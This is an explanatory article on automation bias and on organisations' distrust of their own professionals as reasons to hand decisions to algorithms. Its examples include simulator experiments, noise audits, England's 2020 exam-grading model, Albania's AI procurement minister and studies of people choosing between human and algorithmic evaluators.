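# Automation bias and distrust of human operators as motives for replacing professional judgment with AI

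## What do automation bias and distrust of human operators mean?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists began to study it in the 1990s, mostly in pilots, and researchers have since reported it in medicine, public administration and the military. An operator is a person who runs or supervises a technical system or carries out its decisions. Distrust of human operators is the belief, held by people higher up in an organisation, that those who make or carry out its decisions are too biased, inconsistent or disloyal to leave in charge. Both ideas are used to explain why an organisation takes a decision away from a judge, a doctor or a soldier and gives it to an algorithm, and they are easily confused.

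After a screening mammogram, somebody has to decide whether the woman should come back for more tests. If a radiologist looks at the images and decides, that is professional judgment, meaning that the decision belongs to a trained person who may weigh facts that no rule or record contains. Some of these facts are private information, available to the professional but not to the algorithm, such as a remark about a lump that nobody typed in. Software that marks a suspicious patch or gives the images a risk score is a decision aid as long as the radiologist still decides, and departing from its recommendation is an override. Under full automation, the output takes effect without a person deciding the case, so the all-clear letter goes out without anyone having looked at the images.

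Real programmes often fall between decision aids and full automation. Two people normally read each screening mammogram in the United Kingdom, and a trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites is testing whether software can replace the second reader (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*). Whether a system works as an aid or as full automation also depends on what the remaining person has time to do. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank employee who decides on a loan after an AI system has assessed the customer's credit. If the employee lacks the time, context or skills to judge the case, the decision may be little more than a "rubber stamp", and what is a decision aid on paper works like full automation.

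### Two kinds of error

Two psychologists, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, did much of the early work on automation bias. In a 1998 paper, Mosier and colleagues described people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) takes this as the standard statement of the idea. Relying on cues this way leads to two kinds of error. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour because the software did. An error of commission is acting on the machine's wrong advice. For example, in Mosier's 1992 study of a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist wrongly recommended shutting down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of the pilots did so. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same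 mistake.

Omissions are harder to attribute to automation, because people also overlook things when they have no automated aid. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) addressed this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* by comparing people with and without an aid in the same simulated flight task. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the set-up most fully.

Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. They had to press the correct button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point, for a total of 100 events. Half the students also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always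 right. They had programmed the aid to fail to announce six events and to give a wrong instruction on six others.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 on which the aid was silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses on the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

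Students with an automated aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students who had only their instruments. Students with the aid also followed its wrong instructions about 65% of the time. Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, while 23% followed all six.

The abstract of the 1999 article describes the unaided students as having outperformed the others, which holds for the events on which the aid was silent. Over the whole session, the aided students did better because the aid was right on 88 of the 100 events. If the aid had been connected directly to the buttons, it would have scored 88. A student scored about 84 alone and about 89 with the aid. The student therefore added less than one correct response to what the aid could have scored unattended, and a manager looking at those figures might well question whether the student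 was needed.

Skitka did not draw that lesson. "You cannot program for every possible contingency," she told a reporter for Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). The experiment could not have tested her point, because its designers had foreseen every event and supplied a button and either a gauge or a map for each. The participants had no private information to contribute, and they were undergraduates working for course credit, not pilots. Later studies have counted the same kind of error among professionals. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), for instance, reports a rate of 7% for 28 pathology experts.

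People can evidently defer to a machine while underestimating it. In the 1999 data, students guessed on average that the aid announced 81% of events and gave correct instructions 82% of the time, when both figures were actually 94%. However, students who felt that the aid made them more accurate or relieved them of responsibility did make more errors of both kinds.

### Complacency, attention and trust

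Skitka's group suggested that people follow an instruction that a glance at the gauge would refute because they save mental effort where they can, and the machine's message is a convenient shortcut. In an influential 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey focused on attention. An operator usually has several things to watch and cannot watch them all equally well. When an aid is nearly always right, operators have little reason to keep checking the raw readings, so they tend to turn their attention to other tasks. In the review's account, complacency is this reduced monitoring, while automation bias occurs in the decision itself, when the operator follows the machine's cue without looking further. The same lapse of attention can therefore lead an operator to miss an event when the aid is silent or take a wrong action when it gives a false alarm.

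Parasuraman and Manzey described both phenomena as responses "induced by overtrust in the proper function of an automated system", in a passage that Jovchevski and colleagues quote. They interpreted the evidence as showing that the bias grows when an aid recommends a specific action rather than only helping with the analysis, and that it varies with workload, time pressure and who is accountable for the result.

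The attention account fits a busy cockpit well but fits the 1999 experiment slightly less well. If the students had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have tracked the target better, but they did not. They also reported working just as hard as the others. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in medical tasks where the person had only one thing to do, so divided attention cannot fully explain the bias.

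Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In weak automation bias, the person never looks at contrary evidence that is within easy reach, which resembles negligence. In strong automation bias, the person has seen the evidence and follows the machine anyway, which resembles deference to a supposed authority. Both require that contrary evidence is available and that the person has a realistic chance to use it. Someone with an unreasonable workload who approves whatever appears on the screen may be doing harm, but on this view the cause is the workload rather than automation bias. Alberdi (2009) similarly worried that the word "over-reliance" can suggest the wrong cause and so the wrong remedy, such as more training for an error that training does not address.

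Overreliance means accepting machine advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, define automation bias relative to the machine's actual reliability, as relying on an aid more than its record warrants. Algorithm aversion is preferring human judgment to an algorithm that performs at least as well. Algorithm appreciation is giving advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) links this pattern to analytical tasks in which people see machines as more objective or consistent.

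### The person at the console and the person who buys the system

The automation bias described so far is that of a user who receives a prompt and goes along with it. In arguments about replacement, the term often refers to the bias of a manager or official who adopts the machine because they overrate it. The literature does not consistently separate the two. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define the term as an individual's tendency to over-rely on an automated system, but in the next sentence they describe "individuals and organizations" as favouring the system's output. *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) attributes the bias to "deployers" who believe that a system is objective, neutral or superior to humans.

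The people who decide to introduce automation are seldom the people who work with it. *Wer ist schuld, wenn Algorithmen irren?* (2022), a German paper on who bears responsibility when algorithms err, notes that the employees whom automation directly affects do not make the decision to introduce it. Students in the 1999 flight simulator experiment had ten seconds before a gauge went back to normal, while managers choosing screening software for a health service have months, can ask for trial results, and will not be using the software when it fails. Managers may well overrate the machines they buy, but the experiment is almost no evidence for that, because it studied how people use automation and not how they decide to buy it.

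In the British Post Office scandal, automation bias and distrust of human operators reinforced each other. The Post Office used a faulty accounting system (with no AI in it), and 736 sub-postmasters, the people who ran its local branches, faced wrongful prosecution for embezzlement. Kahn and colleagues treat the case as automation bias because people accepted the system's figures despite substantial evidence against them. To accept the figures, people also had to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves, which was unlikely. The case shows a failure to question a system already in use, but it doesn't explain why the Post Office bought that system.

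### Why replace a professional?

An organisation that overrates a machine may give it work it cannot do. An organisation may also judge the machine fairly accurately but distrust its staff. It may think their decisions are biased, meaning that their errors lean the same way across cases or against a group. It may object to noise, which is unwanted variation between decisions on the same case, as when two radiologists disagree about one image. Distrust may also have nothing to do with accuracy, as when a leader fears that a competent officer will refuse an order.

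This kind of distrust is as old as the research on automation bias. Skitka observed at the start of a NASA report that automated aids entered many workplaces "with the explicit goal of reducing human error". Two decades later, in *Decision-makers' Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) noted that public organisations were adopting algorithms on the promise of overcoming human decision-makers' biases.

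Replacing professionals with a machine need not reflect bias, since the machine may in fact be better. Whether it is better depends partly on what it is compared with, and the flight experiment gave slightly different answers for a person alone and a person with an aid. The answer can also change over time, because professionals who stop practising lose their skill (deskilling), a central problem in Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation".

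An organization may instead replace professional judgment with AI to save money or time. For example, a hospital that cannot find enough radiologists may turn to software without having any opinion about how good radiologists are.

A little notation shows why the choice alone reveals so little. Let *m* and *p* be the percentage of cases that the machine and the person really get right, and let *m′* and *p′* be what the manager believes those percentages to be. Let *s* be the saving in money and time, in the same units. A manager who weighs these things up will replace the person when

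*m′* − *p′* + *s* > 0.

The left-hand side is the same as

(*m* − *p*) + (*m′* − *m*) + (*p* − *p′*) + *s*,

that is, the machine's real advantage, plus the overrating of the machine, plus the underrating of the person, plus the saving. An outside observer learns only that the total is above zero. Suppose the machine gets 88% right and the person 84%, and the manager knows it. The person goes. Now suppose that both get 84% right. The person still goes if the manager puts the machine at 88%, or puts the person at 80%, or judges both correctly and values the saving at four points. From the outside these cases look identical. (Where the worry is loyalty, *p′* stands for the share of orders the leader expects the person to carry out, and accuracy may not enter into it.)

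Asking people for their reasons is of limited help because they tend to give several together. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026), participants who considered automated decisions on matters such as mortgages and prison praised their speed, savings and objectivity, often in general terms that had little to do with the specific case. One said an automated mortgage decision "is not racist", while another valued automation for processing many applications quickly and consistently.

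Professionals also mix their reasons. *AI Reads First* (Blackstone, 2026), a physician's case for letting software read mammograms, criticizes human readers in its reply to two radiologists who would prefer AI to do their paperwork: "But paperwork never missed a cancer. The reading did." The essay also mentions the shortage of radiologists and the cost of treating cancer found late, which is about $183,000 over two years for an insured American woman at stage IV, against $97,000 at stage I or II. It cites a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which software read first, cancer detection rose by 29% with no more false alarms, and the reading load fell by 44%. A hospital that took Blackstone's advice could be acting on any or all of these considerations.

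A trial like the Swedish one can help estimate the machine's real advantage, but it cannot show what a manager believed about the machine and the staff when making the decision. Finding that out requires asking the manager, preferably before the results come in, and then seeing whether the choice changes once the manager has the real figures or once the saving disappears.

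## Why do organisations distrust the judgment of their own professionals?

Organisations give a few main reasons for limiting professional judgment. They may say that professionals are biased against a group, or so inconsistent that the outcome depends on who happens to get the case. They may also say that some are too lenient, do favours for people they know, take bribes, or are tired. An employer who suspects bribery needs different evidence from one who thinks the staff are overworked, but either may decide to replace judgment with a rule or an algorithm.

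Bias against a group is the easiest of these to recognise in a single decision. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that if an employer turns down a well-qualified woman because she is a woman, people can see both the error and its cause. Tiredness and hunger are harder to spot, because nobody can tell from one harsh sentence that the judge was tired or hungry. A Harvard Business Review article, excerpted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Members in the Media*, lists mood, the weather and the time since the last meal among the things that sway professionals' judgments.

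### How bias and noise add up

In their 2021 book *Noise*, Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein treat bias as the average error in a set of judgments and noise as the variability of the errors. Mean squared error, a standard measure of inaccuracy, combines the two:

mean squared error = bias² + noise².

Suppose three assessors at an insurance company price the same claim, which turns out to be worth £10,000. In thousands of pounds:

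| Assessor | Estimate | Error | Error squared | Distance from average estimate | Distance squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | −1 | 1 | −3 | 9 |
| B | 12 | +2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 15 | +5 | 25 | +3 | 9 |
| Average | 12 | +2 | 10 | 0 | 6 |

The bias is 2, so its square is 4. The squared noise is 6, which brings the total to 10, the mean squared error. Squared bias and squared noise always add up to the mean squared error, because each error is the shared bias plus that assessor's distance from the average, and those distances add up to zero.

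If the company eliminated the overpayment but not the disagreement, the mean squared error would fall to 6. If the assessors all said £12,000, it would fall to 4. Disagreement is therefore the bigger problem, and a formula that always gave £12,000 would be more accurate than the assessors. A formula that always gave £14,000 would be just as consistent, but it would have an error of 16, which is worse than the assessors' error.

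The overall average can also hide discrimination. An assessor who overpays every man by £1,000 and underpays every woman by £1,000 has an average error of zero if half the claimants are women. The whole error then counts as variability in the equation, and the bias appears only when someone calculates the average error for men and women separately.

A company can measure how noisy its staff are by running what the book calls a noise audit, in which people who do the same job judge the same realistic case and the company compares their answers. The company doesn't need to know the right answer, because the last two columns of the table would be the same whether the claim was worth £8,000 or £20,000. For the same reason, an audit cannot show whether the staff are biased or whether an algorithm would be more accurate.

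Two of the book's authors ran such an audit at an insurance company. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021) reports a median difference of 55% between underwriters pricing an identical policy, and 43% between claims adjusters. (If one underwriter quotes £7,250 and another £12,750, they differ by 55% of their average.) When the two authors asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected in expert judgments, the median answer was 10%. One executive at the insurer put the annual cost of noise in underwriting in the hundreds of millions of dollars. In a study of criminal sentencing that Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* describes, the average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by three and a half.

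The book divides noise into three types, which cover some of the other complaints. Level noise is variation in how generous or severe people are on average, which includes uneven leniency. Occasion noise is variation within one person, such as a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days, and includes the effects of fatigue. Pattern noise comes from people's different reactions to particular cases.

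Organisations don't have to replace even a very noisy staff. Kahneman would replace judgment with a rule where the task is simple, citing the Apgar score, a short checklist for assessing newborn babies. For more complex work, he prefers to keep the professionals and make them follow a more disciplined process. Organisations can also average independent judgments, which Sibony recommends in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*. If *k* assessors from a large staff price a claim independently, the square of the noise in their average is 1/*k* of that for a single assessor, while the bias stays the same. Paying several people to do each job is expensive, so cost may decide whether an organisation keeps relying on human judgment. Sibony also accepts that an algorithm trained on biased human judgments can remove the noise but introduce a systematic bias.

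### Do rules come from distrust or from evidence?

The historian Theodore Porter thinks distrust of professionals has more to do with politics than with evidence of their errors. In *Trust in Numbers* (Porter, 2020; first published in 1995), he argues that quantitative rigour arises from political and social pressure. Experts keep using their judgment until outsiders stop trusting them, and then have to adopt explicit rules and show their working, whether or not the rules are more accurate.

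Porter's example of successful resistance is the British actuaries, who calculate risks and premiums for life insurance. In Victorian Britain, some insurers collected premiums for years and then failed before they could pay out. A parliamentary committee asked how the government could tell whether a company was sound. Experienced actuaries from reputable firms replied that no fixed procedure would do, because soundness was a matter of judgment and discretion. According to a passage of Porter's book quoted in Surfing Complexity's *Book review* (2024), the worry was that state rules might produce "uniform errors", or bias without noise in the terms of the equation. One actuary, Charles Ansell, feared that the post of government actuary would go to a brilliant mathematician fresh from university with no experience of the business. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *In Numbers We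 Trust*, the actuaries also argued that too much openness would alarm the public, and proposed private understandings with the government instead.

American accountants made much the same case in the 1920s and 1930s and lost. Porter's (1996) *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* describes how their leaders called accountancy an art of interpretation and warned that bare numbers were often misleading. Regulators wanted standard categories anyway, because they feared investors would lose confidence in company accounts. The profession had to set up its own standards board to keep the Securities and Exchange Commission from dictating everything.

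Hagendijk's review essay on the book notes that Porter often asks why one group succeeded where another failed. Porter suggests that the accountants failed where the actuaries succeeded because they were in a weak and exposed position, and courts and regulators would not trust them to interpret the numbers. He suggests defining an elite as those entitled to use discretion in matters of public interest. By that definition the actuaries were an elite and the accountants were not, although nothing in the story shows that the actuaries' judgments were any better.

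One objection is that organisations also adopt rules because rules work. Doctors are not a weak profession, and Porter says they kept their discretion over diagnosis, yet they use the Apgar score, which Kahneman says removes almost all the noise from judgments of a newborn's condition. Federal judges in the United States are not weak either. After research in the 1970s exposed how widely their sentences varied, Congress passed a law in 1984 that led to mandatory sentencing ranges, and variation dropped significantly. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the ranges advisory, and strategy+business reports that the disparity then doubled. Kahneman says the judges were happier after this change. The changes in variation are good evidence that the rules reduced noise, but they cannot show that sentences became more accurate, because sentences have no agreed true value.

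Outsiders may also have good reasons for their distrust. Victorian insurers did fail. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which developed cost-benefit analysis for dams and waterways, worked within a patronage system in which congressmen wanted projects for their districts. Power companies and railways had their own interests in challenging its figures, but the figures could still have been wrong.

I think the objection limits Porter's thesis without refuting it.

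The two explanations predict different responses when a rule turns out to be less accurate than the professionals. An organisation that cares about accuracy should drop the rule, while one that distrusts its professionals may keep it. Porter gives the example of income tax, where he grants that experts with the power to decide what each of us owes might conceivably do better than the tax code. But he says such a system is almost unimaginable, because people would soon suspect the experts of abusing their power.

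Rules don't remove judgment entirely, since somebody has to write them. When the US Army Corps of Engineers and a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, both wanted to build a dam on the Kings River in California, their different methods of cost-benefit analysis gave contradictory results, and the dispute lasted more than a decade.

### Knowledge or favour?

Someone who delegates a decision, whom economists call the principal, can usually see when staff depart from a rule but not why. When an assessor pays £2,000 more than the pricing formula recommends, the principal may not know whether the assessor noticed damage that the form has no box for or the claimant is a friend.

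Suppose that a departure based on real knowledge saves the company £100 on average, and a favour costs it £300. If *q* is the share of departures based on knowledge, allowing them pays only when

100*q* > 300(1 − *q*),

which means that *q* must be above 75%. If 70 out of 100 departures are honest, the company gains £7,000 from them and loses £9,000 on the other 30. A manager who knew this would forbid departures even though most of them were honest and useful. In practice the manager has to guess *q*, and a manager who thinks badly of the staff will guess low.

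Asking staff for written reasons helps only when they can put their reasons in writing. "Transparency is Surveillance", a paper by C. Thi Nguyen, argues that demands for transparency push experts towards decisions they can justify to non-experts. An organisation can also check a sample of decisions afterwards, but only if the right answers eventually become known. In England in 2020 they could not, because the exams that would have supplied them did not take place.

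### Exam grades in England

In March 2020, the British government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, had advised holding them with social distancing, according to its chair Roger Taylor's *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee*. Ministers instead told Ofqual to use teachers' assessments, standardise them across schools and avoid excessive grade inflation. Schools then submitted the grade each pupil would most likely have got in each subject, and ranked the pupils within each grade.

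Ofqual had good reason to expect teachers' grades to be generous. Its *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) summarises earlier research in which about a third of teachers' estimates were too high, half were right and a sixth were too low. For 332,300 pupils who took GCSE English in 2011, teachers' estimates would have put 77% at grade C or above, but only 65% achieved it. Ofqual thought this gap was unusually large, partly because schools themselves had a lot at stake in C grades. Teachers were much better at ranking pupils, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.85 between estimated and actual grades.

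The grades that schools submitted in 2020 showed both bias and noise. They would have raised the share of A* grades at A level, the exams that decide university places, from 7.7% to 13.9%. Almost all the teachers whom Ofqual interviewed had predicted how pupils would do on a "good day". Each prediction might be reasonable, but some pupils have a bad day every year, so the predictions were too high overall. Schools also differed in how generous they were, and a few were severe, according to Ofqual's *Reflections on the Summer Symposium* (2020). Ofqual did not blame the teachers, and called their optimism "entirely natural".

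A statistical model replaced most of the teachers' grades. For each subject in each school, it predicted how many pupils would get each grade, using the school's past results and adjusting for how well that year's pupils had done in earlier exams. It then assigned those grades to pupils in the order their teachers had ranked them. If the model gave a school two A* grades in history, the two top-ranked pupils got them, even if the teacher had proposed five. The model therefore used the teachers' rankings, which were fairly reliable, but not their less reliable judgments of what grade each pupil deserved. Where a school had too few pupils in a subject for reliable statistics, the model gave more weight to the teachers' grades or used them unchanged.

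The design had no good way to use what a teacher knew about an exceptional pupil. A brilliant student at a school with poor results could come top of the list and still get a grade limited by the school's past results. Taylor wrote that this affected about 0.2% of grades and that Ofqual could not tell in advance which ones to change, so it left them to appeals.

Students received their A-level results on 13 August. According to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), the model had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades and raised 2.2%. Four days later, after a public outcry, the authorities announced that students would get the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. As a result, 97.8% of final A-level grades were the teacher's, and the share at A or above was 12.9 percentage points higher than in 2019.

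Many critics objected that the model favoured private schools, whose small classes more often kept their teachers' generous grades. The figures partly support this objection. In 2019, the share of A-level entries graded A or above was 21.4 percentage points higher at private schools than at sixth-form colleges. The model widened the gap to 26.7 points, but the final grades, awarded after the return to teachers' judgments, widened it further, to 28.9.

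Ofqual was therefore largely right to expect grade inflation. The fear that teachers would be biased against groups of pupils had less support. A later Ofqual study found that the teachers' grades were about half a grade higher than results in earlier years, but that most relationships between grades and the characteristics of pupils and schools were "remarkably stable", according to TeachingTimes' *An Evaluation of Centre Assessment Grades From Summer 2020* (2021). Taylor concluded that a better algorithm would not have made the results much more acceptable, because students had no chance to affect their grades by sitting a fair test. Students didn't have that chance with the teachers' grades either, but those grades were higher.

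### Albania's incorruptible minister

In Albania the complaint was corruption. On 11 September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI assistant named Diella would become minister for public procurement and independently assess every bid for a government contract, according to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). Rama presented Diella as immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, as reported in Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). He also said that in Albania "we are all related", which he gave as a reason to distrust even officials who take no bribes. Alfapress' *New York Times*, an account of that newspaper's reporting, quotes the remark and adds that Albania must reduce corruption to join the European Union. Porter's thesis fits well here, since the government had to convince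 outsiders who did not trust its officials.

So far Diella has replaced very little judgment in procurement. It has helped citizens apply for documents and book appointments online, which used to involve bribes. In August 2026 it had not yet begun work on tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). In November, Rama said that the government was ready to start building a new procurement system, in which Diella would help at every stage, from technical specifications to the evaluation of bids. The government's Media and Information Agency, in *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* ("The new model of centralised procurement"), says that people will continue to make the decisions. Rama had announced something close to full automation, but at least for now the plan is for a decision aid. He still aims to run procurement entirely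 through AI, judging by a November headline in 24 Orë's *Rama*.

In the same November speech, Rama defended the existing system's record, saying contracts awarded without competition had fallen from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% the previous year. If those figures are right, most of that improvement came before Diella existed.

Prosecutors have accused senior officials at AKSHI, the government agency that developed Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. The alleged method matters for the case for an AI minister, because prosecutors say the officials set the criteria to exclude certain companies and chose the winner in advance, according to The Albanian Mechanism's *How to Spend €10 Million on Cookies and Chocolate*. Tirana Times' *Was a Key National Security Institution Penetrated by Organized Crime?* (2026) reports that in late August 2026 the authorities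 arrested a businessman whom prosecutors describe as a central figure in the scheme. No court has settled these accusations, and they concern the agency's contracts rather than anything Diella did.

An evaluator who cannot take bribes is little protection against this kind of fraud. If a tender requires experience with a product that only one company has installed, even an honest evaluator will pick that company. Rama's plan would also have Diella help write the specifications, which might help but would give more power to the people who build and control Diella.

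### Performance ratings that managers didn't want

Companies have a milder complaint about managers, that they are too kind to their staff. Typically 60% to 70% of employees receive one of the top two performance ratings, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?*. Managers avoid low ratings because they have to justify them to someone they will keep working with. The ratings are also noisy. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of a rating relates to actual performance.

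Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys tested whether an algorithm would help managers evaluate employees. They gave 242 experienced managers a hypothetical employee to evaluate, along with an algorithm's rating of the employee's customer relationships, which was randomly set to high or low. About 60% of the managers who saw the high rating used it, compared with about 42% of those who saw the low one. Managers who worried more about damaging their relationship with the employee were more reluctant to use the low rating, and they did not seem to have a considered technical objection to it.

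The researchers also gave some managers more control. Letting them adjust the final score made them no more willing to use a low rating, but letting them change how much weight the algorithm gave to different kinds of customer feedback raised use of the low rating to 63%, about the same as for the high one. The researchers attribute this to managers feeling that they understood how the algorithm worked. A company worried about leniency should be a little careful with this result, because a manager who can change the weights may also be able to change the rating, and greater use of the algorithm does not mean that ratings are more accurate.

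The employee was imaginary and had no true level of performance, so the experiment cannot show that managers were wrong to reject the low rating. It does show how an algorithm meant to curb leniency can support it instead, if managers accept high ratings and ignore low ones. An employer could respond by no longer letting managers overrule the algorithm. In 2021 Bloomberg reported that Amazon delivery drivers were receiving automated dismissal emails with no manager involved, although a company with that many drivers to supervise also has financial reasons to automate.

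Humphreys suggests that employers look for patterns in how managers use the algorithm. This partly solves the principal's problem. An employer cannot tell from one override whether the manager had relevant information or was doing a favour, but a manager who rejects nearly every low rating and accepts nearly every high one is probably being lenient, unless the team is that good.

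## Does believing that humans are biased make people prefer an algorithm?

When Edi Rama presented Diella as immune to bribes, he assumed that people who distrust officials would be happier with a machine. Psychologists have tested similar assumptions, mostly by asking people whether a human or an algorithm should assess their own job application, loan or bonus. Believing that a human is biased seems to make an algorithm more attractive, but people often still prefer the human. Many people rate algorithms as less biased than humans but trust humans more.

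### Choosing between an algorithm and a man

Pethig and Kroenung (2022), in *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?*, reasoned that women who expect men to be prejudiced against them should favor an algorithm more when the alternative is a man. In the first of three online experiments, 76 unemployed American women filled in a short profile with details such as age, education and caring duties. Each woman could win 50 cents if her evaluator rated her more likely than another jobseeker to find work within six months. She chose either an algorithm or a human research assistant as her evaluator, and the researchers randomly varied the assistant's gender.

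In the second experiment, people imagined applying for their dream job, and in the third, they imagined applying for a better post at their own company. Men took part in all three.

| | Women, if the human is a man | Women, if the human is a woman | Men, if the human is a woman | Men, if the human is a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: chose the algorithm | 66% | 39% | 71% | 60% |
| Experiment 2: chose the algorithm | 46% | 25% | 36% | 26% |
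| Experiment 3: average preference (1 = definitely the human, 7 = definitely the algorithm) | 3.52 | 3.02 | 3.01 | 2.66 |

The women's results all point the way the researchers expected, but each has a statistical weakness. The first experiment included only 76 women, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to nearly 50 percentage points. In the second experiment, the initial data showed no significant difference, so the researchers recruited 200 more people and then found one. They disclose this in a footnote, but adding participants after looking at the results makes a false positive more likely. The third result was barely below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.0498).

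The third experiment also asked people how objective they expected each evaluator to be, on an 11-point scale. Women rated the algorithm 0.60 points more objective than a male manager and 0.27 points less objective than a female one. Pethig and Kroenung estimate that this difference in perceived objectivity explains a little over half of the shift in preference, but the estimate was only marginally significant. The women also rated objectivity after stating their preference, so some may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

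Men also leaned further towards the algorithm when the human evaluator was a woman. None of the men's shifts was significant at the 5% level, but in the third experiment their shift was too close to the women's to tell the two apart. People may expect their own sex to be kinder to them. The instructions encouraged this thinking, because they told participants to choose whichever evaluator gave them the best chance of success, which may not be the fairest one.

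In the second experiment, even women choosing between a man and the algorithm mostly chose the man. Only 33% of all participants chose the algorithm.

The profile in the first experiment used questions from Austria's public employment service. That agency's own algorithm for predicting jobseekers' chances of finding work gave women lower chances than men with the same characteristics. A woman who chose such an algorithm to avoid prejudice might still have faced it.

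### Less biased, but also less fair

People tend to consider a procedure fair when it is consistent, unbiased and based on accurate information. An algorithm should do well on the first two. In *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) argue that people think it falls short on accuracy because it reduces an employee to numbers and ignores the circumstances behind them.

In the first experiment, 199 people read about a company that was promoting or laying off half its workforce. Some read that an algorithm had chosen the workers, and others that division managers had. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the fairness of the algorithm's decisions at 4.21 and the managers' at 4.92. They guessed that the algorithm considered more factors than the managers did (7.5 on average against 6), and they expected both to pay about equal attention to things like hours worked. But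 they thought the algorithm paid less attention to leadership, attitude and potential (4.53 against 5.43), and people who thought these qualities had counted for less tended to find the decision less fair.

The effect was much smaller in a real organisation. Newman and colleagues asked 1,654 employees of a large private university about a possible new process for deciding promotions, layoffs and pay. The proposal was believable because the employees already knew that changes to personnel policy were coming. They rated an algorithm at 3.35 for fairness and a human resources team at 3.52. The gap had shrunk from half a standard deviation to about a tenth. The difference was slightly larger between a process that emphasised numbers, such as hours worked (3.30), and one that emphasised qualities, such as leadership (3.58). Employees rated the algorithm as fairer when told it would consider leadership,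 but the same description raised the human team's rating by about as much.

These experiments gave participants no reason to think the managers were prejudiced, so the two sets of results contradict each other less than they seem to. A woman who expects a man to rate her lower because of her sex has something to gain from an evaluator that considers only her record, while an employee without that fear may see only what the algorithm would miss.

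### More biased, but more trusted

In the doctoral dissertation *Consumer Responses to Algorithmic Decisions*, Demirdag (2022) reports four studies in which a total of 3,121 people read about a decision on a loan, a bonus or a purchase, made by either a human or an algorithm. Participants generally rated the humans as more biased than the algorithms but also trusted them more, a pattern Demirdag calls "bias tolerance".

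The third study tested whether the tolerance would disappear when decisions were explicitly unfair. Its 1,280 participants read that a bank had approved or rejected their loan application, and half were told outright that the outcome was unfair. For example, some read that a bank agent had turned them down despite finding them more able to repay than other applicants. The pattern held even in this half of the sample.

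Demirdag's explanation is that people want a decision-maker with emotions. Participants rated the human agents as more emotional, and those who saw more emotion tended to be more satisfied with the decision. In the third study, the advantage of seeming emotional was about three times as large as the penalty for seeming biased. People still trusted a decision-maker less the more biased they thought it was, so Demirdag's claim that they "disregard" human bias is too strong. Bias counted against the humans, but other things outweighed it. Participants may have taken an emotional bank agent to mean someone who would listen to them, though it is a little hard to know.

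The fourth study separated collecting and analysing an applicant's data from making the decision. For the data work, people saw no significant difference in bias between humans and algorithms but still trusted humans more, so something other than perceived bias must explain the difference in trust.

People may distrust algorithms partly because they don't know what information an algorithm uses. In a separate experiment in the dissertation, people imagined that a bank had rejected their loan application. Listing the information behind the decision, such as debts, assets and payment record, raised their trust, and raised it more when an algorithm had made the decision. A bank could list this information without explaining how the algorithm works.

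Demirdag's participants had no particular reason to expect prejudice against themselves. The dissertation suggests repeating the work with people who do, such as Asian Americans applying to American universities. If the bias tolerance shrank or vanished among them, that would fit Pethig and Kroenung's results.

### Aversion and appreciation

Older research has produced two apparently opposite findings, algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided betting on it, even when it was more accurate than the human alternative. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that lay people consistently relied on algorithms for numerical estimates, although experts were less willing to.

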